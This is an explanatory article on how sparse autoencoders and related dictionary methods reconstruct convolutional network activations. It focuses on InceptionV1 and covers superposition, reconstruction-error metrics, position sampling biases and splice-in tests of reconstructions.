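# What sparse dictionaries fail to capture in convolutional network activations

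## Convolutional activations, sparse dictionaries and the ways they fall short

A sparse dictionary is a list of directions learned from a neural network's internal activity, so that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates whatever activity the network produces. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, hope that each direction will stand for something a person can name. Most published dictionaries describe language models, but a smaller body of work applies the same method to convolutional networks, which process images. The weighted sum always misses part of the activity, and it may attribute some of the rest to the wrong directions.

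### Feature maps, positions and receptive fields

A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, called a filter, across its input and computes one number at each position. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one part of the image responds to it elsewhere too. A layer has many filters, and the outputs of one filter over the whole image make up one channel. Together the channels form a feature map, a grid of positions that each hold a vector with one entry per channel. A sparse dictionary decomposes these vectors, which record how strongly each filter responds at each position.

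InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, is a 22-layer image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions*. Interpretability papers such as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* call its inception (3b) block "mixed3b". For a 224 by 224 pixel image, this block outputs a 28 by 28 grid with 480 channels, or 784 vectors of 480 numbers each. Every convolution in the network ends in a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, so none of these numbers is negative.

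The channels of mixed3b come from four branches. Each branch reads the same input with a different filter size, and the block then joins the four outputs end to end at every position. The branches also take in different amounts of the picture. The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect it, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width. Start from 1. For each layer on the path, add the filter width minus 1, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it, where a stride is the number of cells that the filter moves between stops. For the 5×5 branch of mixed3b this comes to 1 + 6 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 32 + 32 = 91 pixels. The same arithmetic for the other branches, along the widest route through the earlier layers, gives these values:

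| Branch of mixed3b | Channels | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 filters | 128 | 59 |
| 3×3 filters | 192 | 75 |
| 5×5 filters | 96 | 91 |
| Pooling, then 1×1 filters | 64 | 75 |

Neighbouring positions lie 8 pixels apart, because three earlier layers each halve the resolution. In the 5×5 branch, two neighbours share 83 of their 91 columns of pixels. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* showed that influence follows a Gaussian distribution and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field, so the overlap is smaller in practice. Adjacent vectors will still often describe the same edge or patch of fur. A standard dictionary does not use this overlap, because it receives one vector at a time with no record of its position in the grid.

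### Why single neurons are not enough

Researchers often call a channel a neuron, and the simplest way to interpret a feature map would be one neuron at a time. This works for some neurons. *Curve Detectors* documents ten neurons in mixed3b that each respond to curves around a particular orientation. But in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the later layer mixed4e that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a common property and found none. Images optimised to excite the neuron instead show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Such neurons are polysemantic, and they make it hard to follow a computation through the weights, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the link between them stands for 25 possible connections.

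*Zoom In* also shows this mixing arising between two layers. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in one neuron. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons, while later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

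*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) expresses the idea geometrically. Suppose that each feature, meaning a property that the network represents, has its own direction in activation space. An n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. A network can therefore store more features than it has channels, but the features interfere with one another, so when one is active, many others appear to be faintly active too. This interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because few are then active together and a ReLU can remove much of the noise.

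Elhage and colleagues tested this on a very small network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The data were synthetic, and they say it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks. They also describe an opposing effect that matters for image models. A ReLU acts on each channel separately, which somewhat encourages features to line up with channels. Word embeddings and the main activations of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, have no such preferred axes.

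A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) lists other causes, including features that sit at an angle to the neuron axes. If this were the only cause, 480 well-chosen directions would describe mixed3b completely. Under superposition they would not, because a decomposition with no more directions than the layer has dimensions cannot give each feature its own direction, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. The dictionary then has to be wider than the layer.

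### The sparse autoencoder

The problem of learning such a dictionary predates neural network interpretability. In the 1990s Olshausen and Field decomposed natural images into sparse sums of learned patterns and, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts, found a surprising agreement with the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex. In that work the data were images, and the sparse factors modeled neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that neurons have since become the data, and the factors to infer are features.

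In symbols, the task is to write each activation vector x as approximately Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions and z is a list of coefficients, almost all of them zero. Conventional methods search for a new z for every x, which takes too long for large models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead trains a network with one hidden layer to produce z in a single step. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study of language models, give the standard form, here in slightly simpler notation:

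z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder and the second the decoder. Each entry of z belongs to one hidden unit, or latent. Row i of W, together with entry i of c, determines when latent i fires, and column i of D is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. The vector b is an offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder puts back. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to lower the loss

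‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term is the sum of the coefficients times a constant λ, which the researcher has to tune. What the researcher really wants to limit is L0, the average number of latents active on one vector, but gradient descent cannot work on a count, so the sum stands in for it.

The TopK variant drops the stand-in and uses only the squared distance as its loss. Its encoder, z = TopK(W(x − b)), keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is k. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* mentions the drawback that every vector gets the same number of latents, however much structure it contains. On a feature map, a position in blank sky gets as many latents as one on a dog's face.

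Most of the direct evidence on convolutional networks comes from InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) covers the five layers from conv2d0 to mixed3b and, briefly, mixed4e and mixed5b. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) covers mixed4a to mixed4e. Other convolutional architectures, such as ResNets, have received much less attention.

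The two studies used different dictionaries. A dictionary's width is its number of latents, and its expansion factor is the width divided by the number of channels. Gorton used the L1 penalty. For mixed3b, Gorton used an expansion factor of 8, at first on only the 96 channels of the 5×5 branch, which gives 768 latents. Bozoukov used TopK with k = 32 and an expansion factor of 16 on whole layers. For the 512 channels of mixed4a, that gives 8,192 latents, of which about 0.4% fire at any one position.

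Gorton and Bozoukov both drew ten positions from each training image and favoured those with large activations, since most positions show background and respond weakly. Gorton sampled in proportion to activation size, while Bozoukov took the ten largest. This saves a great deal of computation, but it means the dictionaries were trained on few or none of the weak activations, and a low error on a sample of strong activations is weak evidence of a low error on the rest of the grid.

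### Reconstruction and error

The reconstruction error is the vector e = x − x̂. It follows at once that

x = x̂ + e

exactly, for every vector and every dictionary, good or bad. Nothing in the layer's activity vanishes. Whatever the latents fail to rebuild is in e.

Take a layer with three channels and the activation x = (4, 2, 1). Let the dictionary have one latent along each axis, with no offset, and let TopK keep two of them. The coefficients 4 and 2 survive and the 1 does not, so the reconstruction is (4, 2, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 1). The squared length of x is 16 + 4 + 1 = 21 and that of the error is 1. The error is thus 1/21 of the squared length, or about 5%. (A related measure, the fraction of variance unexplained, divides by the variance of the activations instead.)

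The L1 penalty does worse on the same vector. With these three directions held fixed, the loss is lowest when each coefficient equals the channel's value minus λ/2, or zero where that would be negative. The third coefficient reaches zero only when λ is at least 2, and at λ = 2 the other two coefficients also shrink by 1 each. The reconstruction is then (3, 1, 0) and the error is (1, 1, 1), which is 3/21 or about 14% of the squared length, although the same two latents are active as before. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage of active coefficients as one reason for preferring TopK.

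Whether a five percent error is harmless depends on the next layer. A filter there that reads mainly the third channel would receive a 0 from the reconstruction instead of the original network's 1.

### Missing content and misdivided content

No active latent represents the value 1 in the third channel, so this value stays in the error as missing content. A dictionary can also fail on content it does reconstruct, by dividing it among latents in a way that does not match the network's own features. The size of the error does not indicate this mismatch.

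The same small example shows why. Suppose a single latent in the direction (2, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, replaces the latents along the first two axes. With a coefficient of about 4.5 it produces (4, 2, 0) again, and the error is still (0, 0, 1). L0 falls from 2 to 1, and the sum of the coefficients falls from 6 to about 4.5, so the L1 loss is lower too. If the first channel stood for fur and the second for the boundary of an object, the dictionary would have merged two features into one and improved on both sparsity measures. The merged latent would reconstruct vectors with fur and no boundary poorly, but if the training images contain few of those, the extra error adds little to the training loss.

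Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per vector. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but it would reveal no structure. So a researcher who reduces the error by adding latents may recover missing content but divide it among the latents in the wrong way.

Some of the ways SAEs divide features wrongly are already known from toy models, where the true features are known in advance. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), plain SAEs generally recover those features in favourable conditions but fail in specific ways when the features form a hierarchy. A general latent may split into several narrower ones (feature splitting), or it may fail to activate where a narrower latent already includes its direction (feature absorption). The problem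 also has a spatial form in images. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues that this happens because a standard SAE has no built-in assumption about which image patches are adjacent.

Real networks come without a list of true features, and there is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, and a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They use the third, though they admit it is slightly circular. Any claim that a dictionary divides content wrongly depends on some such definition, so misdivided content is harder to demonstrate than missing content, for which one can at least measure the length of e.

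Neuron 376 in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. Gorton's SAE appears to split it into two latents, one for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries in the same orientation. Gorton considers the latents clearer than the neuron, based on images sampled across the full range of activation, but presents them as an example, not as the result of a systematic test. The two latents may well be easier to name than the neuron was, but that does not establish that InceptionV1 itself uses them as two features. Accurate reconstruction would not establish it either, because a single latent along the neuron's own axis would reconstruct its value just as well.

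## How large the reconstruction error is

A large reconstruction error shows that a dictionary has failed to capture part of the activations, whatever its latents stand for. Papers report the error as a mean squared error, a fraction of variance unexplained or an R². All of these depend on how many latents the dictionary has, how many of them fire and which positions the researcher measures, but papers on convolutional networks seldom state all three.

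### Mean squared error, FVU and R²

The mean squared error (MSE) spreads the squared length of the error over the channels. For one vector with d channels, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, define it as

MSE = ‖x − x̂‖² / d

and an average over many vectors gives the figure for a layer. For the activation (4, 2, 1) with the error (0, 0, 1), the MSE is 1/3. If every activation in the layer were twice as large, a dictionary that missed the same third channel would have the error (0, 0, 2) and an MSE of 4/3, although it would have lost the same share of the activity. An MSE therefore means little to a reader who does not know the scale of the layer. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, relies mainly on a relative measure for this reason.

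The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is such a measure. It divides the total squared error by the total squared distance of the activations from their average, and R² is 1 minus the FVU. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write it for a whole table of activations A, with one row per vector:

R² = 1 − ‖A − Â‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²

Here Â holds the reconstructions, and every row of Ā is the average activation. A dictionary scores 1 if it reconstructs every activation exactly and 0 if it always outputs the average.

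The FVU's denominator uses distances from the average instead of plain squared lengths, and this affects the result. Suppose a channel is 9 on half of the vectors and 11 on the other half, and a dictionary always outputs 10. The squared error is 1 each time and the mean squared activation is 101, so the error looks like 1%. The variance is only 1, so the FVU is 100%, which is fairer because the dictionary cannot tell the two cases apart. The two ways of dividing can differ a good deal in InceptionV1, because no channel is ever negative and so every channel that fires at all has an average above zero.

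Rescaling the channels beforehand also changes the measured error. Suppose one channel has a variance of 99 and another a variance of 1. A dictionary that reproduces the first exactly but gives only the average of the second leaves 1% of the variance unexplained. If the researcher first divides each channel by its standard deviation, both variances become 1 and the same dictionary leaves 50% unexplained. Fel and colleagues standardise their activations this way, while Sharma only subtracts the average, so their R² values do not measure quite the same thing.

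### Why the error needs L0 and width beside it

A perfect R² is trivial to achieve if the number of active latents is not limited. In a layer of InceptionV1, where all values are zero or positive, a dictionary with one latent per channel can copy the activation. Its R² is 1 and its L0 is the number of active channels, but a researcher learns nothing from it that the channels didn't already show. Copying a layer with negative values takes two latents per channel, one for each sign.

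Between this extreme and a very sparse dictionary, the error falls gradually as L0 rises. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports errors at several values of L0 for dictionaries with 8,192 latents, using photographs from the COCO dataset. For DINOv2-base, a vision transformer (a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches), the error is 0.39 with 32 active latents, 0.35 with 64 and 0.30 with 128. A reader who saw the first and last errors without their L0 values might conclude that one dictionary was much better, when it had only used four times as many active latents.

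Dictionary width has a less regular effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports R² for CLIP ViT-L, another vision transformer, with roughly 20 active latents per vector. In layer 23, R² rises from 67.2% with as many latents as dimensions to 76.8% with 64 times as many. In layer 11, it changes little, from 74.7% at the smallest width to 75.1% with 4 times as many latents as dimensions and 73.5% with 64 times as many. A wider dictionary can match a narrower one by leaving its extra latents inactive, so the drop at the largest width must come from training.

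### Strong positions and weak positions

On a feature map there is a further complication, because the weak background vectors far outnumber the strong ones on objects.

The same dictionary can have two correct error percentages on the same image, depending on how the error is averaged. For example, a feature map might have 100 positions, with 90 on the background and 10 on an object. Each background vector has a squared length of 1 and a squared error of 0.8, so the dictionary loses 80% of it. Each object vector has a squared length of 100 and a squared error of 10, so the dictionary loses 10%. The average activation is zero in this example, so squared length can stand in for variance. Pooling all positions gives a total error of 72 + 100 = 172 out of 90 + 1,000 = 1,090, or 16%. Averaging the percentages across positions gives (90 × 80% + 10 × 10%) / 100, or 73%.

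The definition of R² above is the pooled one, so it mostly reflects the strong positions. A biased sample of positions, like the ones that Gorton and Bozoukov used for training, pushes the figure further in that direction. If a researcher also measured the error on positions chosen by their two rules, the imaginary dictionary would get these results (taking magnitude to mean the length of the vector):

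| Positions measured | Share on the object | Pooled error | Average error per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10% | 16% | 73% |
| Drawn in proportion to magnitude | 53% | 11% | 43% |
| The ten largest | 100% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row the background has vanished from the measurement, and the two averages agree.

Training the dictionary also favours the strong positions, because the squared loss weights a 10% error on an object vector a hundred times as heavily as a 10% error on a background vector. The L1 penalty adds a further bias. In the three-channel example of the previous section, a penalty of λ = 2 took 1 off each coefficient, and the error on (4, 2, 1) was 14%. If that activation is shrunk to a fifth, (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), every coefficient drops to zero and the whole vector is lost. TopK with two active latents leaves an error of about 5% in both cases, since it keeps the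 largest values whatever their size. Gorton's L1 dictionaries should therefore be worse on faint background than on objects, even without the effect of the sampling, while Bozoukov's TopK dictionaries don't have this particular bias.

Pooled figures can be this misleading in real networks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured a vision model in which the longest patch vector was 57 times as long as the median one and a single direction held 96.2% of the variance. The SAE's total FVU was 0.013, which looks excellent, but its "content" FVU was 0.343. Dividing the total FVU by the 3.8% of the variance outside the dominant direction gives almost the same value as the content FVU, so nearly all of the error must lie outside that direction. After a test-time intervention on 50 neurons reduced the ratio of longest to median vector length to 2.3, the total FVU was about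 thirty times higher, at 0.415, while the content FVU rose by only a quarter, to 0.429.

In InceptionV1, the unevenness comes instead from the contrast between objects and background, and neither Gorton nor Bozoukov reports its size. It is also unclear which average a researcher should use. If the faint vectors are mostly noise, the pooled figure is better, because a large relative error on noise matters little. But a classifier may use the background as evidence, such as water behind a boat, and a researcher checking for this needs to know how well the dictionary describes the background positions. Reporting the FVU separately for strong and weak positions would make it unnecessary to choose one average.

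### Published values for convolutional networks

Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov reports a reconstruction error. Bozoukov uses TopK, which fixes L0 at 32. Gorton lists the penalty λ for each layer, from 10⁻⁷ in conv2d0 to 5 × 10⁻⁶ in conv2d1 and conv2d2, but readers cannot work out L0 from λ without knowing the scale of the activations. So for the convolutional network with the most dictionary research, the literature contains examples of clear latents but no figure for reconstruction error.

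The evidence for other architectures is only a little better. Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries on ResNet50 and on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. They plot error against sparsity for ConvNeXt, but their table of metrics gives R² values only for DINOv2. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) uses ResNet-18, a small network that averages each channel over all positions just before classification. The SAE's input is this averaged vector, so there is only one vector per image. Olson and colleagues likewise used one vector per image from the final layer of a ResNet.

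| Study | Network and layer | Vectors | Width | L0 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton | InceptionV1, conv2d0 to mixed3b | Spatial, ten per image, by magnitude | 2 to 8 × channels | Not printed | Not printed |
| Bozoukov | InceptionV1, mixed4a to mixed4e | Spatial, ten largest per image | 16 × channels | 32 | Not printed |
| Sharma | ConvNeXt-Tiny, final stage | Spatial, all 49 positions | 8,192 | Not printed | 0.9978 |
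| Fel and colleagues | ConvNeXt, 7 × 7 feature map | Spatial, 49 per image | 10,240 | Several levels, plotted | Squared error, plotted only |
| Flovik | ResNet-18, after average pooling | Pooled | Not printed | Not meaningful | Reconstructions plotted only |
| Olson and colleagues | ResNet, final layer | Pooled | 8, 16 and 32 × channels | 4 to 256 for TopK | MSE, plotted only |

The table has only one R² value, with no corresponding L0. Sharma fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny to classify 70 aircraft families, then trained an SAE on the activations from every position in the 7 by 7 feature map just before the final pooling. On test images, the dictionary left 0.22% of the variance unexplained. This is very low, and there are reasons to doubt that the dictionary is very sparse.

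The penalty in Sharma's loss is 0.01 times the mean of the coefficients over all 8,192 latents, while the MSE is a mean over 768 channels. In the form of the loss used in the previous section, with a squared length and a plain sum, λ is 0.01 × 768 / 8,192, or about 0.0009. Whether this is weak depends on the scale of the activations. Sharma also describes no limit on the length of the decoder's directions, so training can lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving a coefficient and doubling the length of its direction. Gorton prevents this by multiplying each coefficient by the length of its direction. The dictionary also has ample room to copy the 768 channels with both signs, which takes only 1,536 latents. This doesn't prove that hundreds of latents fire at each position, but without an L0, the figure of 0.9978 could reflect either a sparse description or something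 close to a copy.

The images also affect the error. Sharma cropped each photograph to the aircraft, which removes much of the background, and a network tuned to aircraft has less to represent than one that separates a thousand classes. For comparison, Fel and colleagues report 89.5% for a TopK dictionary on DINOv2 with 2,000 latents, 90% of them inactive on a typical vector. The data, the treatment of the channels and probably the L0 all differ between the two studies, so the ten-point gap should not be attributed to the difference between convolutional networks and transformers.

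### Why a pooled vector is easier to reconstruct

The table mixes two kinds of task. A dictionary on a spatial layer has to reconstruct the activations at each position, while one on a pooled vector only has to reconstruct their average over the image, which loses much of the detail.

Averaging activations over positions can reduce the share of variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the activation at each of 49 positions is the sum of a shared part with variance 1 and a local part with variance 4 that is independent between positions. A dictionary that captures only the shared part leaves 4/5, or 80%, of the spatial variance unexplained. Averaging over the positions cuts the local variance to 4/49, or about 0.08, so the same dictionary leaves 0.08/1.08, or 7.5%, unexplained. In a real network, neighbouring positions see overlapping parts of the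 image, so their local parts cancel less completely and the reduction is smaller.

The pooled vector is also the input to the final classifier, and training shapes it to separate the classes. Flovik's ResNet-18 had to separate only the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and one latent dominated the average activations for nearly every class. If the vectors of each class cluster tightly around their own average, a few directions will account for most of the variance, and a high R² would mainly mean that the dictionary captures which class an image belongs to. When Flovik used the same SAE settings on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the latents overlapped much more between classes. Flovik attributes this to the limits of such a simple autoencoder.

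Flovik's autoencoder is unusual because its encoder is linear, with no ReLU or TopK step, so the encoder and decoder together form a single linear map. This map can copy the 512 channels exactly if it has 512 latents. With fewer latents, its reconstruction error can't be lower than that of principal component analysis, which finds the best linear approximation for a given number of directions. The coefficients can be negative and will almost never be exactly zero, so the L0 would be close to the total number of latents.

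Olson and colleagues reach a similar view of pooled ResNet features. They tested their dictionaries on images unlike those in ImageNet and concluded that the ResNet's features are so specific to ImageNet that they make the autoencoding task trivial. The more general features of DINOv2 and CLIP were harder to reconstruct at first. This fits the argument about classes, but the comparison uses MSE, which could also be lower for the ResNet if its activations are smaller.

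The pooled vector may need more active latents for a faithful description than the vector at a single position, because a position usually shows one or two things, while the average over an image contains traces of everything in it. This probably matters little for photographs of single objects, like most of those in Imagenette, but it might matter a lot for street scenes.

### Equal errors, different dictionaries

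Even a fully documented R² does not show which directions the dictionary contains. Fel and colleagues trained the same SAE on the same DINOv2 activations several times, changing only the random seed. They matched the directions from two runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, so identical dictionaries would score 1. TopK scored 0.54, which means that many directions had no close counterpart in the other run, even though the dictionaries had an R² of 89.5%.

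The archetypal SAE requires each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The training set contains far too many activations to use directly, so the method first reduces them to 32,000 cluster centres and builds the directions from those. A relaxed version lets each direction deviate from such an average by a small, bounded amount. On DINOv2, the relaxed version had an R² of 89.3%, practically the same as TopK, and a stability of 0.93.

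For the convolutional networks, Fel and colleagues instead compared dictionary directions with the classifier's weight vectors, one for each class. They found the direction closest to each vector and averaged the scores, with 1 again meaning perfect alignment. With about 32,000 latents, TopK scored 0.17 on ConvNeXt and 0.31 on ResNet50, while the relaxed archetypal SAE, at its loosest setting, scored 0.56 and 0.62. The advantage on ConvNeXt reversed with 512 latents, where the same setting scored 0.12 and TopK 0.17. In a second test, they made collages of four objects, gave each dictionary exactly as many latents as there were kinds of object, and checked whether some latent could detect each kind. On pooled ResNet activations, TopK was right 82% of the time and the relaxed archetypal SAE 96%.

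Some of this advantage may come from how the dictionary is made. Cluster centres in a layer close to the output are likely to resemble class averages, and a classifier's weight vectors tend to point towards the averages of their classes. A dictionary made from cluster centres would then score well on alignment whether or not the network uses those directions for anything else.

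## How much of the network's computation the error carries

A reconstruction error harms a network only through later layers. Each filter in those layers responds to a particular combination of channels, so the damage depends on the error's direction as well as its size.

### Why a small error can do a lot of damage

For the example activation (4, 2, 1), the TopK dictionary loses only the third channel, which holds about 5% of the squared length. A 1×1 filter in the next layer with weights (0, 0, 1) uses only that channel, so it loses all of its input.

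A larger error can also leave a filter's output unchanged. The L1 dictionary reconstructs the same activation as (3, 1, 0), with an error of about 14%. A filter with weights (1, −1, 0) computes the difference between the first two channels. Both channels shrank by the same amount, so the filter's output is 2 both before and after reconstruction.

Replacing x with its reconstruction lowers a filter's output before the ReLU by w · e, where w is the filter's weights and e is the reconstruction error. For an error of a given length, this product is zero if the error is perpendicular to the weights and largest if it is parallel to them. The ReLU can remove the change if the filter's output was far below zero, but if the output was only just above zero, a small drop can make the ReLU return zero.

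Even a very high R² leaves room for such losses. Sharma's dictionary on ConvNeXt-Tiny left 0.22% of the variance unexplained. The layer it was trained on has 768 channels, so an average direction holds 1/768 of the variance, or about 0.13%. The unexplained variance could therefore include all of one average direction and most of a second. R² does not show whether the error is concentrated like this or spread over hundreds of directions.

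The usual training loss does not prevent a concentrated error. Bozoukov's loss is the MSE alone, which penalises errors of equal size equally, whether or not the next block depends on the direction they lie in. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *FACE* about the last step of a classifier, where a linear layer computes a score for each class and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the linear layer's weights are large, a tiny error in the activation can change the probabilities substantially.

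### The splice-in test

In a splice-in test, a researcher replaces a layer's activations x with their reconstructions at every position, runs the rest of the network with its weights unchanged, and measures how much the output changes. In the complementary test, the researcher replaces x with only the error e. If the network still classifies a fair number of images correctly, the error must contain information about the classes.

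The activation is exactly the sum of its reconstruction and its error, but the network's results when tested on each part separately need not add up to its result on the whole. For example, a unit might sum three channels, subtract 6.5 and apply a ReLU. It outputs 0.5 for the activation (4, 2, 1), but zero for both the reconstruction (4, 2, 0) and the error (0, 0, 1), because their sums, 6 and 1, are below 6.5. Redundancy has the reverse effect. If either of two channels is enough to recognise a class, and the reconstruction keeps one while the error keeps the other, the network will pass both tests.

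In a network like InceptionV1, failing the error-only test is also much less informative than passing it. The later layers have only received inputs without negative entries, while an error vector usually has many and is much shorter than a normal activation. The network may therefore fail because the input is so unusual, even if the error contains a good deal of useful information.

### The recovered share

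To compare results between networks, researchers often convert the outcome of a splice-in test into a recovered share:

(M(reconstruction) − M(ablated)) / (M(original) − M(ablated))

M is a measure of performance, such as accuracy. "Ablated" means the researcher has removed the layer's information, for example by setting all its activations to zero or to their average. A share of 1 means the reconstruction works as well as the original activations, and a share of 0 means it works no better than ablating the layer.

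A reconstruction with a recovered share of 90% can still miss enough of the layer to increase the network's mistakes by almost a quarter. If accuracy is, hypothetically, 70% for the original network, 63% with the reconstruction and 0.1% after ablation, the recovered share is 62.9 / 69.9, or 90%, but the network makes 37 mistakes in every 100 images instead of 30.

Much of this contrast comes from the low baseline. If every image's activations are replaced with the same average, the rest of the network gives the same answer every time, which is right for 0.1% of images when there are 1,000 equally common classes. Any reconstruction that distinguishes images at all will beat that. A more demanding baseline would be a crude reconstruction of the layer, such as one that keeps only its few directions of highest variance. If that gave an accuracy of 50%, the dictionary would recover 13 of the remaining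 20 percentage points, or 65%.

Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. If the number of correctly classified images falls from 70 to 63, the network might be getting seven more images wrong, or it might be getting twenty more wrong and thirteen others newly right. Agreement, the share of images for which the original and spliced networks choose the same class, avoids this problem. So does the KL divergence between their output probabilities, which is zero only if the probabilities are identical, so it also detects changes in confidence that don't change the top class.

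### How errors add up across positions

In a convolutional network, the next layer usually combines errors from many positions. For example, a 5×5 filter might sum one channel over 25 positions with equal weights, where the true signal is 1 at each position and the error has a typical size of 0.2.

Suppose we sum over 25 positions, each with a signal of 1 and an error of size 0.2. The signal adds up to 25. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they partly cancel, and their sum is typically about √25 = 5 times a single error, or 1. The error therefore falls from 20% of the signal to 4%. If the dictionary instead makes the same error at every position, the errors add up to 5, which is still 20% of the signal.

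Errors in a real feature map probably lie between these extremes, because neighbouring positions see much of the same picture. If any two of the 25 errors have the correlation ρ, their sum grows by a factor of √(25 + 600ρ):

| Correlation between errors | Growth of the error | Error as a share of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × | 4% |
| 0.1 | 9 × | 7% |
| 0.5 | 18 × | 14% |
| 1 | 25 × | 20% |

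Average pooling is the extreme case of such a filter. Over a 7 by 7 grid, it reduces independent errors to a seventh of their size and leaves a systematic error unchanged. Other filters compare positions, for example by adding the ten cells on the left side and subtracting the ten on the right. This cancels a constant error exactly, but independent errors still grow by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Independent errors could therefore disturb edge and texture detectors in the next layer while hardly affecting the final class scores.

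Some errors in sparse dictionaries are systematic because of how the dictionaries are designed. The L1 penalty shrinks active coefficients toward zero wherever they occur. A feature with no latent of its own is missing from the reconstruction wherever it appears. TopK can also produce more scattered errors, when a latent is just strong enough to enter the top k at one position but slightly too weak at the next.

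Pooling can magnify a systematic loss, such as the loss of a weak but uniform background. An image might have 90 background positions with activations of length 1, all pointing in one direction that represents water, and 10 positions on a boat with activations of length 10, all pointing in another. A dictionary that reconstructs the boat perfectly and drops the water loses 8% of the total squared length (90 out of 1,090). But after averaging over the 100 positions, the original activation has a length of 0.9 in the water direction and 1 in the boat direction, so the classifier would lose a signal almost as strong as the one it keeps.

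### Factorizations of the last layer

The clearest splice-in results on convolutional networks come from non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), a method older than the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on them. NMF approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, one of concept directions and one of coefficients. Unlike an SAE, it typically uses far fewer directions than the layer has channels and does not limit how many are active at once.

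Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, applied NMF to the last feature map of ResNet50, one class at a time. They contrast it with supervised methods such as *Interpretable Basis Decomposition* (2018), which learn concept directions from labelled examples. Only average pooling and a linear layer follow this feature map, and so the effect of the error has an exact formula. In the notation used here, the score of a class with weights w and offset a is

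score = w · mean(x̂) + w · mean(e) + a

where the means run over all positions. The error affects the score only through its own average, and only in the direction of the class weights.

The factorization was tested by feeding the reconstructed feature map to the rest of the network, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for the 200 bird species of the CUB dataset. With 30 or more concepts per class, accuracy fell by 2 to 5%. Principal component analysis did slightly better than non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), and k-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster, did worst.

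Several features of this test made it easy. Each factorization had to describe images of only one class, and the classification test included only the top five classes as candidates. No later nonlinear layer could amplify the errors. The result shows that a few dozen directions can preserve most of the information needed for classification from the last feature map of one class at a time. It provides little evidence about a single dictionary for a thousand classes or about a layer in the middle of the network.

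Zhang and colleagues also asked people to match a highlighted image region to one of five concepts. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, participants chose correctly 74% of the time with NMF and 38% with principal components, even though principal components preserved the network's predictions slightly better. So a good splice-in result is not evidence that people can understand the directions.

Bhusal and colleagues repeated this kind of test on ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, with 25 concepts per class in the penultimate layer. They selected images that the original network classified correctly, so any mistake had to come from the reconstruction. With CRAFT, an NMF method that works on image crops, accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%. For English springer dogs, the top predicted class stayed the same, but the probabilities changed considerably.

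Their own method, FACE, adds the KL divergence between the original and the reconstructed predictions to the loss. On ImageNet it compares as follows with CRAFT and with ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues:

| Method | ResNet-34: MSE | ResNet-34: KL | MobileNetV2: MSE | MobileNetV2: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.117 | 0.469 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.191 | 0.400 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.221 |

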